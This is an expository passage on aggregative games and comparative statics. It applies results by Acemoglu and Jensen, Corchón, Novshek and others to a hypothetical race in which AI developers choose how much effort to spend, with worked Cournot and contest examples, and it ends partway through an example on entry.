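# Aggregative games and comparative statics when AI developers' efforts are strategic substitutes

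## What is an aggregative game, and what does it mean for AI efforts to be substitutes?

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and a single number that summarizes all players' actions, such as their total. Economists use these games to study firms that share a market, people who contribute to a public good, and rivals who compete for a prize. A race between AI developers is an aggregative game if each developer cares how much its rivals spend in total but not how that spending is divided among them.

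If a new developer joins an AI race, or one developer pauses, does the race as a whole speed up or slow down? Effort here means the resources, such as compute and research staff, that a developer puts into advancing capability. A developer may be a company or a state project. A newcomer adds its effort to the total and a pausing developer takes its effort away, but the others may respond by changing their own effort. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one of three developers cuts its effort by 10 units. If each of the other two adds 3, they offset 6 of the 10 and total effort falls by 4. If each adds 6, total effort rises by 2, and the pause has made the race faster. If each cuts its effort by 3 instead, total effort falls by 16. Which of these happens depends on what makes the other two developers raise or lower their effort.

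### Players, best replies and equilibrium

The players in this race are the developers, and each chooses a level of effort. A player's payoff is what it gets from the result, minus its costs. For a developer, this might be the value of being first times the chance of being first, minus what it spends on chips and salaries. A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If a developer's two rivals spend $10 billion each and it would do best by spending $12 billion, then $12 billion is its best reply. An equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best reply, so no developer would gain by changing its own budget while the others kept theirs.

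Comparative statics is the study of how an equilibrium changes when a condition outside the players' control changes. For example, one could compare AI developers' total effort before and after a government starts to subsidise one developer's electricity. Such a subsidy is a positive shock, meaning a change that raises the marginal payoff of effort (the gain from one more unit) for at least one player and lowers it for none. Comparative statics does not describe the path from one equilibrium to the other. Corchón (1993) deliberately left dynamics out of *Comparative Statics for Market Games*, arguing that the adjustment processes economists had used were hard to justify.

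### Why a rival's effort may discourage or provoke

Efforts are strategic substitutes if a player wants to do less when its rivals do more, and strategic complements if it wants to do more. A developer that drops its plans for a data centre because a rival has announced a larger one is treating efforts as substitutes, while one that doubles a training run because a rival is catching up is treating them as complements. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, introduced these terms and defines them by whether more aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises the extra profit its competitors would earn from playing slightly more aggressively themselves.

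Whether efforts are substitutes is a separate question from whether a rival's effort harms other developers. In a race, a rival's effort usually lowers the other developers' chances of winning, and so their payoffs. But their response depends on how much they would gain by spending another billion dollars, and a rival's effort can increase that gain even if it leaves them worse off.

More effort by rivals can lead a developer to put in either less effort or more. Suppose that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Each unit it puts in then gives it one percentage point of a chance when total effort is 100 units, but only half a point when total effort is 200, so it may scale back or drop out as the race gets more crowded. On the other hand, a developer with no serious rival gains little from extra effort because it would very probably win anyway. Once a rival draws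 close, each further unit may settle the outcome, so the leader has more reason to put in effort. Both effects can occur in the same contest at different levels of rivalry. *The Geometry of Aggregative Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2005) includes contests among the games in which a player's best reply first rises and then falls as rivals' combined effort grows from zero.

Bulow and colleagues show that firms' choices can be substitutes or complements whether the firms compete in quantities or in prices. Competition in quantities is the usual textbook case of substitutes, but it can also produce complements if demand has constant elasticity (a one per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage). One therefore has to write down the payoffs to check whether AI developers' efforts are substitutes, because knowing that they compete on scale, say, is not enough.

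### Replacing many rivals with one total

Write x_i for the effort of developer i and X for total effort, the sum of all the x_i. In an aggregative game, one can write the payoff of every developer as

Π_i(x_i, X)

with nothing else about the rivals in it. This is the definition that Acemoglu and Jensen (2013), in *Aggregate comparative statics*, adopt, with room added for outside conditions such as costs, which are what changes in a comparative-statics exercise. They also allow aggregates other than the plain sum, provided that the aggregate is additively separable: one may first transform each player's action by an increasing function, then add up the results, then transform the total by another increasing function, which takes in the standard kinds of mean and sums that give some players' efforts more weight than others'.

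A developer with ten rivals has to forecast one number instead of ten. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a subsidy can track that number instead of tracing how every developer reacts to every other.

Under the aggregative assumption, a developer whose two rivals spend 30 and 10 is in the same position as one whose rivals spend 20 each. That would be wrong for a state project that worries about a foreign competitor's progress but not a domestic one's, or for a developer that learns mostly from one particular rival's publications. The assumption restricts the analysis only when there are three or more developers, because with two, a developer that knows X can subtract its own effort to find its rival's.

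The standard example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Firm i produces x_i, the price P(X) falls as total output X rises, and the firm's profit is

x_i·P(X) − C_i(x_i)

where C_i is its cost of production. Only x_i and X appear, so the game is aggregative. Take a price of 100 − X and a cost of 10 per unit. If the rivals together produce 30, a firm that produces x earns x·(60 − x), which is largest at x = 30. If the rivals produce 50, it earns x·(40 − x), and the best it can do is x = 20. Twenty more units from rivals lead the firm to cut its own output by ten. Outputs in this market are strategic substitutes, because each unit that a rival sells lowers the price that the firm would get for one more unit of its own.

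There is a general test behind this example. A player's own action enters its payoff twice, directly and through X, while a rival's action enters only through X. Using subscripts 1 and 2 for derivatives with respect to the first and second arguments of Π_i, the marginal payoff of effort is therefore Π₁ + Π₂, and an extra unit from a rival changes it by Π₁₂ + Π₂₂. When actions are single numbers, the aggregate is a plain sum and payoffs are smooth, Acemoglu and Jensen show that the game has strategic substitutes if and only if

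Π₁₂ + Π₂₂ ≤ 0

for every player. In the Cournot example Π₁₂ is −1 and Π₂₂ is 0, so the condition holds. It may be tempting to look at Π₁₂ alone, which would be right if each player took X as given. But a large developer's own spending moves the total noticeably, and the second term accounts for this.

Contests for a prize are aggregative as well, and they are closer to an AI race. The general contest payoff in Acemoglu and Jensen is

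V_i·h_i(x_i) / (R + H(h_1(x_1) + … + h_n(x_n))) − c_i(x_i)

Here V_i is the prize's value to player i, the function h_i converts effort into competitive strength, H combines the strengths of all n players, and c_i(x_i) is the cost of effort. If R is positive, there is some chance that nobody wins. The formula covers patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention, and contests over political favours. Corchón also lists technological competition among the applications of his theory, along with the overuse of common resources, pollution and the private funding of public goods.

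Reinhard Selten made the first systematic study of aggregative games in a German-language book of 1970. He also introduced what economists now call the backward reply, which is a player's best reply that is consistent with a given value of the aggregate, where the aggregate includes the player's own action. William Novshek used it in 1985 to prove that Cournot markets have an equilibrium under much weaker assumptions than earlier writers had needed. Corchón, whose working paper became a journal article in 1994, worked out how entry and outside shocks affect total and individual actions, but under conditions strict enough to guarantee a single equilibrium. Acemoglu and Jensen then determined the direction of such effects without requiring a single equilibrium, using one method for games with strategic substitutes and another for games that need not have them. None of these works deals with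 AI, so how well their definitions fit AI developers has to be judged separately from whether the theorems are true.

### The running example: a contest between developers

The simplest contest that can represent an AI race gives developer i the payoff

V·x_i/X − c_i·x_i

V is the value of the prize, which is the same for every developer. The prize might be the profits or strategic position that go to whoever first builds some highly capable system. Developer i's chance of winning is x_i/X, and c_i is its cost per unit of effort. This is a basic Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In a Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning is its effort, or a function of its effort, divided by the sum of that quantity over all players. The basic version follows from the general formula above if R is zero, effort counts directly as competitive strength, and cost rises in proportion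 to effort.

Some invented numbers show how the payoff works. Let V be 100 and let each unit of effort cost 1. Developer A spends 10, while B and C spend 20 each, so X is 50. A has a 20 per cent chance of winning, worth 20, and a net payoff of 10. B and C each have a 40 per cent chance and a net payoff of 20. Now let B spend 30 more. X becomes 80, A's chance drops to 12.5 per cent, and its payoff drops to 2.5. If B and C had each added 15 instead, A would be in the same place. (These efforts are not an equilibrium. They only illustrate the formula.)

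The same numbers show that such a race is wasteful. If all three developers halved their original efforts, to 5, 10 and 10, their chances of winning would not change and each would save half its costs. A's payoff would rise from 10 to 15, and those of B and C from 20 to 30. No developer can achieve this alone, because halving only its own effort would lower its chance of winning. More generally, Corchón notes that if payoffs are smooth and fall as the total rises, then for any equilibrium in which players choose actions in the interior of their range, some other set of actions would leave all of them better off.

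The formula is undefined if nobody spends anything, because X is then zero. Cornes and Hartley give every player a payoff of zero in that case. Zero effort by every developer therefore cannot be an equilibrium, because a developer that spent a trivial amount while the others spent nothing would be certain to win the prize.

We can represent the events of interest as changes to this notation's symbols. Entry adds another developer's x_i to the sum. A developer gains an advantage when its c_i falls, through cheaper chips or a more efficient training method. A higher V raises the marginal payoff of effort for every developer, and V might rise if governments come to see the prize as a matter of national security. A pause fixes one developer's x_i at zero, or at some level below what it would otherwise choose, and the others then choose their best replies.

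The model so far leaves out safety, timing and secrecy. Effort affects only the chance of winning, and the prize is worth V however carelessly the winner built its system. Total effort therefore measures how hard developers race, which may not track how dangerous the race is. All developers choose their effort once and simultaneously, so none of them starts with a lead, watches a rival's progress or runs short of money halfway. In equilibrium, each developer's effort is a best reply to the others' actual effort. A developer that wrongly believed a rival had a large hidden project might put in far more effort than the model predicts.

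## Why can general theory not sign the effect of a shock when efforts are substitutes?

To sign an effect is to work out whether it is positive or negative, without needing to know its size. When a subsidy leads one developer to spend more, its rivals respond, it responds to them in turn, and efforts may settle at a new equilibrium. Economists can sign the overall effect while knowing very little else about the game if efforts are strategic complements, but they generally cannot if efforts are substitutes, because the rivals' responses then work against the original change and may outweigh it.

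### Complements: every response pushes the same way

Suppose three developers each raise their effort by 0.3 units for every unit increase in their two rivals' combined effort. A subsidy leads developer 1 to add 1 unit, and its rivals respond by adding 0.3 each. Developer 1 then adds another 0.18 in response to their combined increase of 0.6, while each rival adds another 0.09 in response to the other's increase. The rise in total effort grows from 1 unit to 1.6, then 1.96, and eventually settles at 2.5. If developers 2 and 3 had responded only to developer 1, and developer 1 had not responded to them, the total would have risen by 1.6. Who responds to whom changes the size of the effect but cannot make it negative, because no developer ever has a reason to cut its effort.

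Donald Topkis introduced the general class of games with strategic complements in 1979, and Xavier Vives developed it further. These games may have several equilibria, but they always have a smallest one, in which every player's action is at its lowest, and a largest one, in which every player's action is at its highest. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that a positive shock never lowers any player's action in either of these two equilibria. In outline, the argument starts from the set of all combinations of efforts in which every developer's highest best reply is at least its effort in that combination. Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem implies that the largest combination in this set is the largest equilibrium. A positive shock raises best replies, so every combination already in the set stays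 in it, and the largest equilibrium cannot fall. A similar argument covers the smallest equilibrium.

The proof does not rely on smooth payoffs or small shocks. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, also report that players who start at any equilibrium and keep playing best replies after the shock reach an equilibrium at least as high as the old one.

Milgrom and Roberts use an arms race as one of their examples. Each of two countries gets a benefit that depends on its lead over the other, and each extra unit of lead is worth less than the one before. When one country arms, the other's lead shrinks (or its deficit grows), so another unit of arms becomes worth more to it. If two states valued the gap between their AI capabilities in this way, their efforts would be complements, and a subsidy to one would tend to raise the effort of both.

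### Substitutes: the responses push back

Now suppose that a rival's effort discourages. Developer 1 is the leader, and a shock raises its effort by 1 unit. Developers 2 and 3 watch only developer 1, and each cuts its own effort by 0.7 for every unit that the leader adds. The change in total effort is

1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4

A positive shock has slowed the race. Efforts here are strategic substitutes, but the game is not aggregative, because developers 2 and 3 care which of their rivals is spending.

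Keep the slope of −0.7 but let every developer, including the leader, reply to the sum of the others' efforts. Write d_1, d_2 and d_3 for the changes in the three efforts between the old equilibrium and the new one, and D for the change in the total. The others' efforts change by D − d_i from developer i's point of view, so

d_1 = 1 − 0.7(D − d_1)

d_2 = −0.7(D − d_2)

d_3 = −0.7(D − d_3)

Moving each developer's own change to the left gives 0.3d_1 = 1 − 0.7D, and 0.3d_2 = 0.3d_3 = −0.7D. Adding the three equations gives

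0.3D = 1 − 2.1D, so D = 1/2.4 ≈ 0.42

Substituting D back into the equations, we find that developer 1's effort rises by about 2.36 and each rival's falls by about 0.97. The shock now raises total effort, even though others' effort discourages each developer just as much as before.

Developers 2 and 3 now respond to each other as well as to the leader, and each cuts its effort less because the other is also cutting. If developer 1 stayed 1 unit above its old effort, each rival would cut by 0.41 instead of 0.7, and their combined cut of 0.82 would no longer fully offset the leader's extra unit. Developer 1 also now responds to its rivals' cuts by expanding further, which makes everyone's change about 2.4 times as large but does not alter its sign.

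The gap between the two cases widens as the number of developers grows. With ten developers, if the leader added one unit of effort and the nine followers each cut theirs by 0.7, total effort would fall by 5.3. If all ten instead responded to the sum of the others' efforts, the total would rise by 0.14.

Replying to a common total therefore restores the sign here, provided that no developer cuts by more than its rivals add. This means each slope must lie between −1 and 0, but the slopes need not be equal. If the total fell, every developer that the shock does not touch would end up with more effort, because its slope is in that range, and the developer that benefits from the shock would also have more. But the total cannot fall if every developer has more effort. With steeper slopes, it can. If developers 2 and 3 had slopes of −1.5 and developer 1 ignored its rivals, an increase of 1 by developer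 1 would lead developers 2 and 3 to cut by 0.6 each, and the total would fall by 0.2. Acemoglu and Jensen, who call the aggregative structure critical to their results on substitutes, use backward replies and a condition named local solvability to extend this reasoning well beyond straight-line replies.

However, developers might never reach the new equilibrium. If all three revised their budgets simultaneously, each responding to the others' latest budgets, the change in the total would go from 1 to −0.4, then to 1.56, then to −1.18, and the swings would keep growing. If they took turns, they would approach the new equilibrium. With complements and a slope of 0.3, simultaneous revision also approached the new equilibrium.

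### What one can prove without a common total

The proof for complements relies on a smallest and a largest equilibrium, which do not exist when a game with substitutes has several equilibria. If every developer's effort were at least as high in one equilibrium as in another, and some developer's were higher, that developer would face at least as much rival effort and so would want to do no more than in the other equilibrium, which is a contradiction. Between any two equilibria, then, some efforts must be higher and others lower. For a similar reason, a positive shock cannot lead to a new equilibrium in which some developers do less and none does more. Little else holds for substitutes in general, so total effort can rise or fall, as the leader example shows.

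Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, looked for extra conditions under which a positive shock raises every player's action. They separate the shock's direct effect on a player from its indirect effect, which comes from rivals who also have a reason to do more. In their test, each player first chooses its best reply to its rivals' old equilibrium actions under the new conditions. Each player then replies again, this time to rivals who have all made those first moves. If best replies are continuous and every player still wants to do at least as much as in the old equilibrium, the game has a new equilibrium in which nobody does less than before. This is because best replies to any actions between the old equilibrium and the first moves stay within that range, so the range must contain an equilibrium.

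Suppose three developers each respond to the total effort of the other two, and a shock directly raises each one's effort by 1. If the response slope is −0.4, the increase of 2 in the others' total leads each developer to cut its effort by 0.8 in the second step. Each effort is then still 0.2 above its original level, so the test succeeds. If the slope is −0.7, the second step leaves each effort 0.4 below its original level and the test fails, even though all three efforts are about 0.42 higher in the new equilibrium. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a failed test does not show that anyone's effort falls.

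In one of Roy and Sabarwal's examples, a government splits a subsidy between two firms that have equal costs and share a market with a straight-line demand curve. Both firms produce more only if each gets between one third and two thirds of the subsidy. A firm that gets less than a third cuts its output, because the effect of its rival's expansion outweighs the effect of its own share of the subsidy. But adding Roy and Sabarwal's formulas for the two outputs shows that total output rises by the same amount however the government divides the money.

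In another example, which is closer to a race, three players each choose a probability of success, at a cost that rises with the square of that probability, and those who succeed draw lots for a reward. Roy and Sabarwal find that a larger reward makes all three choose a higher probability as long as none of them is certain to succeed, and they extend the result to any number of players.

Unlike a larger reward, a subsidy to one developer directly affects only that developer. The two-step test cannot succeed for such a shock if rivals' effort strictly discourages a developer's own, because the unsubsidized developers have no direct effect to offset the indirect one. Their efforts also cannot rise along with the subsidized developer's. Roy and Sabarwal asked when everybody does more, but for the pace of an AI race it is often more useful to ask whether total effort rises when some developers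 do more and others less.

### Turning substitutes into complements

With two players whose efforts are substitutes, one can reverse the order of one player's actions, so that less effort ranks as "higher", and then apply the theory of complements. This generally fails with three players who all affect one another, because at least two of them must be ordered in the same direction and so remain substitutes for each other. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, proves that for games on networks such a relabelling works if and only if the players can be divided into two groups with no strategic links within either group.

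The leader example meets Neary's condition, with developer 1 in one group and its two followers in the other. The theory of complements then confirms that developer 1's effort rises and the followers' efforts fall. Because these changes have opposite signs, the theory does not sign the change in total effort. Relabelling also helps little with a shock that benefits both groups, such as a rise in the value of the prize. In the relabelled game, that shock pushes one group up and the other down, so it no longer counts as a positive shock.

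### Why calculus does not settle it

The older method is to differentiate the developers' first-order conditions. At an equilibrium where every developer's effort is in the interior of its range, these conditions set each developer's marginal payoff to zero. If they are smooth and their linear approximation has a unique solution, the implicit function theorem gives the change in equilibrium efforts after a small shock. The three-developer calculations above have this form, with 0.3 and −0.7 as the slopes of the best replies at the equilibrium.

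Write s for the list of direct effects, A for the table of slopes and d for the resulting changes in effort. Then d = s + Ad, and if the rounds of response die out,

d = s + As + A²s + A³s + …

When efforts are complements, no term in the sum is negative, so the sum isn't negative either. When efforts are substitutes, the direct effects are positive or zero, the first responses are negative or zero, the responses to those are positive or zero, and so on. The sign of the sum then depends on the sizes of the slopes, so it isn't enough to know that developers reduce their effort when rivals increase theirs. Each developer has a separate slope for each rival, which makes six slopes for three developers and ninety for ten, and nobody is likely to have good estimates of them all.

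Even if analysts know every slope, their answer holds only near the equilibrium where they measured them. Escobar (2024), in *Comparative statics in strategic form games*, points out that the method works only for small shocks. The entry of a large developer and a complete pause are both large shocks. If the game has several equilibria, a large shock may also eliminate the one the analysts were following, and efforts then jump to another.

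Harks and von Falkenhausen (2018), in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*, add that the method requires exact knowledge of the model. They instead look for the worst effect a shock could have across a class of models. In their example, taken from Bulow and colleagues, a firm has one market to itself and shares another with a rival. When the price in its own market rises from 50 to 55, the firm moves some production there, its rival expands in the shared market, and the firm's profit falls from 3,750 to 3,721.5. Harks and von Falkenhausen prove that, with straight-line demand and costs that rise at a constant or increasing rate, such a price rise can reduce a firm's profit by at most 6.25 per cent if there are two firms, and by at most 25 per cent for any number of firms. This result limits the loss of profit but does not sign the change in total effort.

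Escobar's own theorem requires a large shock. Each player must gain more from raising its action under the new payoffs than it did under the old ones, even if its rivals have raised theirs in the meantime. Then for every old equilibrium there is a new one in which no player does less. Escobar applies this to contests in which there is some chance that nobody wins, and finds that a large enough increase in the prize raises efforts even though a small one might not. But the condition must hold for every player, so a subsidy to a single developer fails it, however large the subsidy is, because the other developers' payoffs don't change.

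## How do Acemoglu and Jensen recover a definite sign?

Tracing a shock through ten developers one response at a time requires ninety slopes, one for each developer's response to each rival. Acemoglu and Jensen need none of these slopes, because they consider what each developer would do if total effort equaled a given number, then look for a number that matches the sum of the resulting choices. This approach leads to two groups of theorems. The first applies when efforts are strategic substitutes and gives the sign of rivals' responses. The second applies when, roughly, no developer cuts its effort by more than its rivals add, and gives the sign of the change in total effort.

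### From many players to one number

Take again the market in which the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10. A firm whose rivals produce Y does best by producing (90 − Y)/2. Write Q for a trial value of total output. If the total is Q and the firm produces x, its rivals must be producing Q − x, so x is a best reply only if

x = (90 − (Q − x))/2

which gives x = 90 − Q. This is the firm's backward reply to Q. At a total of 60 it is 30, because the rivals then produce the other 30, and 30 is the best reply to 30. An output of 25 would not do, because the rivals would then be producing 35, to which the best reply is 27.5.

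With three such firms, the backward replies add up to 3(90 − Q). This sum is 90 at a trial total of 60, which is too much, and 30 at a trial total of 80, which is too little. The sum equals the trial total only at Q = 67.5, which is the equilibrium, with each firm producing 22.5. With two firms, the same calculation gives an equilibrium total of 60.

The method is no harder to apply when the firms differ. Suppose a government pays the first of the three firms 4 for each unit it produces. That firm's backward reply becomes 94 − Q, the other two firms' replies stay the same, and the three replies sum to Q when Q is 68.5. The subsidised firm now produces 25.5 and its rivals produce 21.5 each. The first firm's output has risen by 3 and its rivals' combined output has fallen by 2, offsetting two thirds of that increase, so the total has risen by 1.

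In general, let B_i(Q) be the set of player i's backward replies, the actions x_i that are best replies when the others' actions add up to Q − x_i. Let Z(Q) be the set of all sums of one backward reply from each player. Then Q is an equilibrium total if and only if Q belongs to Z(Q). This reduces a game with any number of players to a search for fixed points in a single variable. If the aggregate is not a plain sum, one first undoes the transformations and then does the same. Cornes and Hartley proved in 2012 that, with three or more players and an aggregate that strictly increases in every action, backward replies exist only for the additively separable aggregates that Acemoglu and Jensen allow.

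A firm may have several backward replies to the same Q, or none. If its best reply has slope r, its backward reply has slope r/(1 + r). In the market above, r is −1/2, so the backward reply falls by one unit for each unit that Q rises. As long as r is greater than −1, an extra unit from rivals still raises the total after the firm has responded. Each total then corresponds to only one level of rivals' output, and so to only one backward reply, as Selten showed. But a firm with a slope of −2 cuts two units for each unit that its rivals add, so the total falls when its own output falls. Its backward reply therefore rises with Q, even though outputs are strategic substitutes. Such a firm may also have a second backward reply to the same total, which is to produce nothing. Much of the technical work behind the theorems deals with cases like this.

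### What follows from substitutes alone

Theorems 1 to 4 apply to any aggregative game with strategic substitutes in which players choose from closed and bounded sets and payoffs satisfy weak continuity conditions. Payoffs need not be smooth or concave, and choices can be discrete. The theorems therefore cover a developer that must choose between zero, one and two data centres, and a developer that faces a large fixed cost it can avoid only by staying out of the race.

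By Theorem 1, such a game has an equilibrium, and its equilibria include one with the smallest total and one with the largest. Totals are single numbers, so they can always be ranked, unlike lists of actions.

Many existence proofs assume concave payoffs to ensure that players' best replies do not jump. Novshek (1984), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, the working paper behind his 1985 article, does not need this assumption. He starts from a trial total so high that the price is zero and every firm's backward reply is to produce nothing, so the replies add up to less than the trial total. He then lowers the trial total gradually and assigns each firm a backward reply that never falls along the way. If a larger reply becomes available to a firm, he moves the firm up to it, as long as this does not push the sum above the trial total. Because the trial total falls and the sum of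 the replies does not, the two eventually meet, and the assigned replies at that point form an equilibrium.

The procedure can get stuck before then if the backward replies that a firm has been following run out. This happens only if the firm's best reply is somewhere steeper than −1. Novshek then raises the trial total again, keeps every other firm on the path it has already followed, and moves the stuck firm along a different path. He shows that the gap must change sign as the total rises, so there is an equilibrium in this case too.

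Acemoglu and Jensen call the sum of the assigned replies, as a function of Q, the Novshek selection. They define it slightly differently, which also avoids a problem that Nikolai Kukushkin had found in the original proof. They extend it down as far as possible, and its lower end is the largest equilibrium total. A similar search that starts from low totals finds the smallest. The construction needs no concavity because it depends only on players doing less when their rivals do more. Best replies may jump, but only downwards. The equilibrium does not have to be unique either, because one can follow the largest and smallest equilibrium totals as conditions change.

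If best replies can jump up, there may be no equilibrium. Novshek gives an example with two firms that have constant but different unit costs. The demand curve has a nearly flat stretch, and at some output levels, more output from a rival increases what a firm gains from expanding. One firm's best reply jumps up past the point where it would have met the other's, so the market has no equilibrium in which both firms choose definite outputs.

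Theorem 2 concerns what Acemoglu and Jensen call a shock that hits the aggregator. Such a shock enters everyone's payoff as if the total had grown, so that player i's payoff becomes

Π_i(x_i, X + t)

In a market, t could be a fall in demand. In an AI race, it could be the effort of a government project whose budget the legislature has fixed, if the developers treat that effort like any rival's. By the theorem, an increase in t lowers both the smallest and the largest equilibrium value of X, the players' total excluding t.

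Plotting the sum of the selected backward replies against Q shows why. Equilibria lie where the graph meets the 45-degree line. With a plain sum, a one-unit increase in t shifts the graph one unit to the left, because players who face a total of Q and a shock of t + 1 are in the same position as players who face Q + 1 and t. At the largest equilibrium, the graph either slopes down or slopes up more steeply than the 45-degree line. In both cases, the shift moves the crossing to the left. If the crossing disappears, the largest equilibrium total can only jump down, because the shift does not create a crossing above the old one.

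Theorem 3, on entry, follows almost at once. A newcomer's effort affects the incumbents in the same way as an increase in t, so entry lowers the smallest and largest values of their combined action. In the market with a price of 100 − Q, a third firm reduces the first two firms' combined output from 60 to 45. The newcomer produces 22.5, so total output rises to 67.5, but Theorem 3 does not guarantee a rise. Acemoglu and Jensen point out that the total including the entrant's action can fall in games with strategic substitutes, as economists have long known from the Cournot model.

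Theorem 4 covers a positive shock to a single player, such as a subsidy to one developer. To prove it, Acemoglu and Jensen treat all of that player's rivals as one. They can do this because Theorem 2 implies that the rivals' combined action falls when the player does more, even after the rivals have all responded to one another. The game then has, in effect, two players, so Acemoglu and Jensen can reverse the order of the first player's actions. The subsidised player's smallest and largest equilibrium actions rise (or at least do not fall), and the corresponding combined actions of its rivals fall. If players also lose when their opponents do more, and the shock directly benefits the player it affects, that player ends up better off and at least one other worse off.

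This result does not extend to a shock that reaches several players at once, such as an increase in the value of the prize, because the direct and indirect effects on each of them would conflict. Theorem 4 also does not determine the direction of the change in total effort, because one part of it rises and the other falls. The earlier example of a leader and two followers with slopes of −1.5 is consistent with the theorem, and total effort falls in it.

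### What it takes to sign the total

Theorems 5 to 8 replace the assumption of substitutes with conditions on the shape of payoffs. They apply to what Acemoglu and Jensen call nice aggregative games. In these games, payoffs are smooth and players can choose any action in a closed and bounded range. Each player's payoff is also concave in its own action, or satisfies a slightly weaker condition, so any action with a marginal payoff of zero is a best reply. Best replies at the edge of the range must also meet a condition that matters below.

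If the aggregate is a plain sum, the marginal payoff Π₁ + Π₂ depends only on the player's own action and the total, so Acemoglu and Jensen write it as a function

Ψ_i(x_i, Q)

and treat x_i and Q as separate variables. In the market with a price of 100 − Q, Ψ is 90 − Q − x, and setting it to zero gives the backward reply x = 90 − Q in one step. A player satisfies local solvability if the derivative of Ψ with respect to its own action is not zero at any point where Ψ itself is zero. It satisfies uniform local solvability if this derivative is negative at every such point. The name comes from the implicit function theorem, which implies that near such a point one can solve Ψ = 0 for the player's own action once Q is fixed.

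To see what the derivative measures, suppose that a firm produces one more unit and its rivals produce one fewer, so that the total and the price stay the same. The firm now has more units to sell, so it loses more revenue whenever a further unit pushes the price down. Its marginal payoff therefore falls, here by 1. In a Cournot market generally, the derivative is

P′(Q) − C″(x)

where P′ is the slope of the demand curve and C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output. It is negative whenever demand slopes down and marginal cost is constant or rising. It can also be negative when marginal cost is falling, as long as the fall is slower than the fall in price along the demand curve.

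Write Ψ_x and Ψ_Q for the two derivatives of Ψ. The slope of a player's best reply is then

−Ψ_Q/(Ψ_x + Ψ_Q)

At a strict maximum the denominator is negative, so the slope is greater than −1 exactly when Ψ_x is negative. Uniform local solvability therefore rules out a player cutting its effort by at least as much as its rivals add, but allows smaller cuts and any increase. Some players may reduce their effort when rivals add more while others increase theirs, and the same player may switch from one response to the other as the total grows.

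Theorem 5 states that a nice game has an equilibrium, again with a smallest and a largest equilibrium aggregate. Under Theorem 6, if every player also satisfies uniform local solvability, a positive shock to any number of players raises each of these aggregates or leaves it unchanged. The condition implies that each player has at most one backward reply to any Q and that these replies vary continuously. Their sum is therefore a continuous curve, which starts on or above the 45-degree line and ends on or below it. A positive shock raises the curve, so the first and last points where it meets the line both move to the right. If the curve could drop suddenly, raising it might remove the last meeting point and leave only lower ones. The argument works for both large and small shocks, even if an equilibrium disappears and the players jump to another.

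Entry also raises the smallest and largest aggregates, which include the entrant's own action, and the increase is strict if the entrant is active (Theorem 7). The proof is similar, because the entrant's action adds to the sum of the backward replies.

Theorem 8 deals with individual players. Once the total is known to have risen, one can take that rise as given and work out how each player's backward reply changes. Under uniform local solvability, a player that the shock does not directly affect does less if its Ψ_Q is negative and more if it is positive. A player that benefits directly is sure to do more if its Ψ_Q is zero or positive. If its Ψ_Q is negative, the direct and indirect effects on it have opposite signs. Unlike the theorems on totals, this one holds only for small changes, and only at equilibria where every player's action is in the interior of its range.

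Ψ_Q is the same expression as Π₁₂ + Π₂₂, so efforts are strategic substitutes if and only if Ψ_Q is never positive. Each group of theorems therefore restricts a different derivative of the same function. Corchón's strong concavity condition restricts both, requiring Ψ_x and Ψ_Q to be strictly negative everywhere. This puts the slope of every best reply between −1 and 0 and allows only one equilibrium. In a Cournot market, strong concavity amounts to two conditions that Frank Hahn used in 1962 to show that the equilibrium is stable, with one of them made strict.

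| | Substitutes (Theorems 1–4) | Uniform local solvability (Theorems 5–8) | Corchón's strong concavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main condition | Ψ_Q ≤ 0, if payoffs are smooth | Ψ_x < 0 wherever Ψ = 0 | Ψ_x < 0 and Ψ_Q < 0 everywhere |
| Smooth, concave payoffs | Not needed | Needed, in a weak form | Needed |
| Several equilibria | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Entry: incumbents' combined action | Falls | Not signed | Falls |
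| Entry: total, entrant included | Not signed | Rises | Rises |
| Positive shock to one player: its own action | Rises | Not signed in general | Rises |
| Positive shock to one player: rivals' combined action | Falls | Not signed | Falls |
| Positive shock to one or more players: total | Not signed | Rises | Rises |

When a game has several equilibria, the entries refer to the smallest and largest equilibrium values, and "rises" and "falls" include the case of no change. A game that meets both groups' conditions has all the signs in Corchón's column, even if its equilibrium is not unique.

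Acemoglu and Jensen's model of private donations to a public good shows how the two conditions differ. When other people give more, a donor is in effect richer, because they could keep giving the same amount and enjoy more of the public good with no loss of private consumption. If people want more private consumption as they get richer, the donor gives less, so donations are strategic substitutes. If people also want more of the public good as they get richer, the donor's cut is smaller than the increase in others' gifts, and uniform local solvability holds. A new donor then reduces the combined gifts of existing donors but raises the overall total. A donor for whom private consumption is an inferior good, meaning they want less of it as they get richer, gives more when others do.

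The theorems also cover players who make several choices. In another of Acemoglu and Jensen's applications, each firm chooses both its output and how much to invest in technology that lowers its marginal cost. AI developers similarly divide their money between computing power and research into more efficient training. With several choices, Ψ becomes a list of marginal payoffs, and local solvability requires the matrix of its derivatives to have a nonzero determinant. Acemoglu and Jensen find that if demand slopes down and production costs are convex in output and technology together, cheaper technology for one firm raises total industry output.

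Contests for a prize generally have neither strategic substitutes nor strategic complements, so Acemoglu and Jensen sign their totals with Theorems 6 and 7.

### When entry lowers the total

To find a market with strategic substitutes in which entry reduces total output, one needs strong economies of scale. Let the price be 40 − Q, and let each firm have a capacity of 20 units and a cost of

30q − 0.75q²

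when it produces q. Marginal cost is then 30 − 1.5q, which falls from 30 for the first unit to zero at full capacity. If its rivals produce Y, the firm earns

q(10 − Y) − 0.25q²

This is concave in the firm's own output, and the best reply is 20 − 2Y when Y is below 10 and zero otherwise. When Y is below 10, the firm therefore cuts its output by two units for each unit its rivals add.

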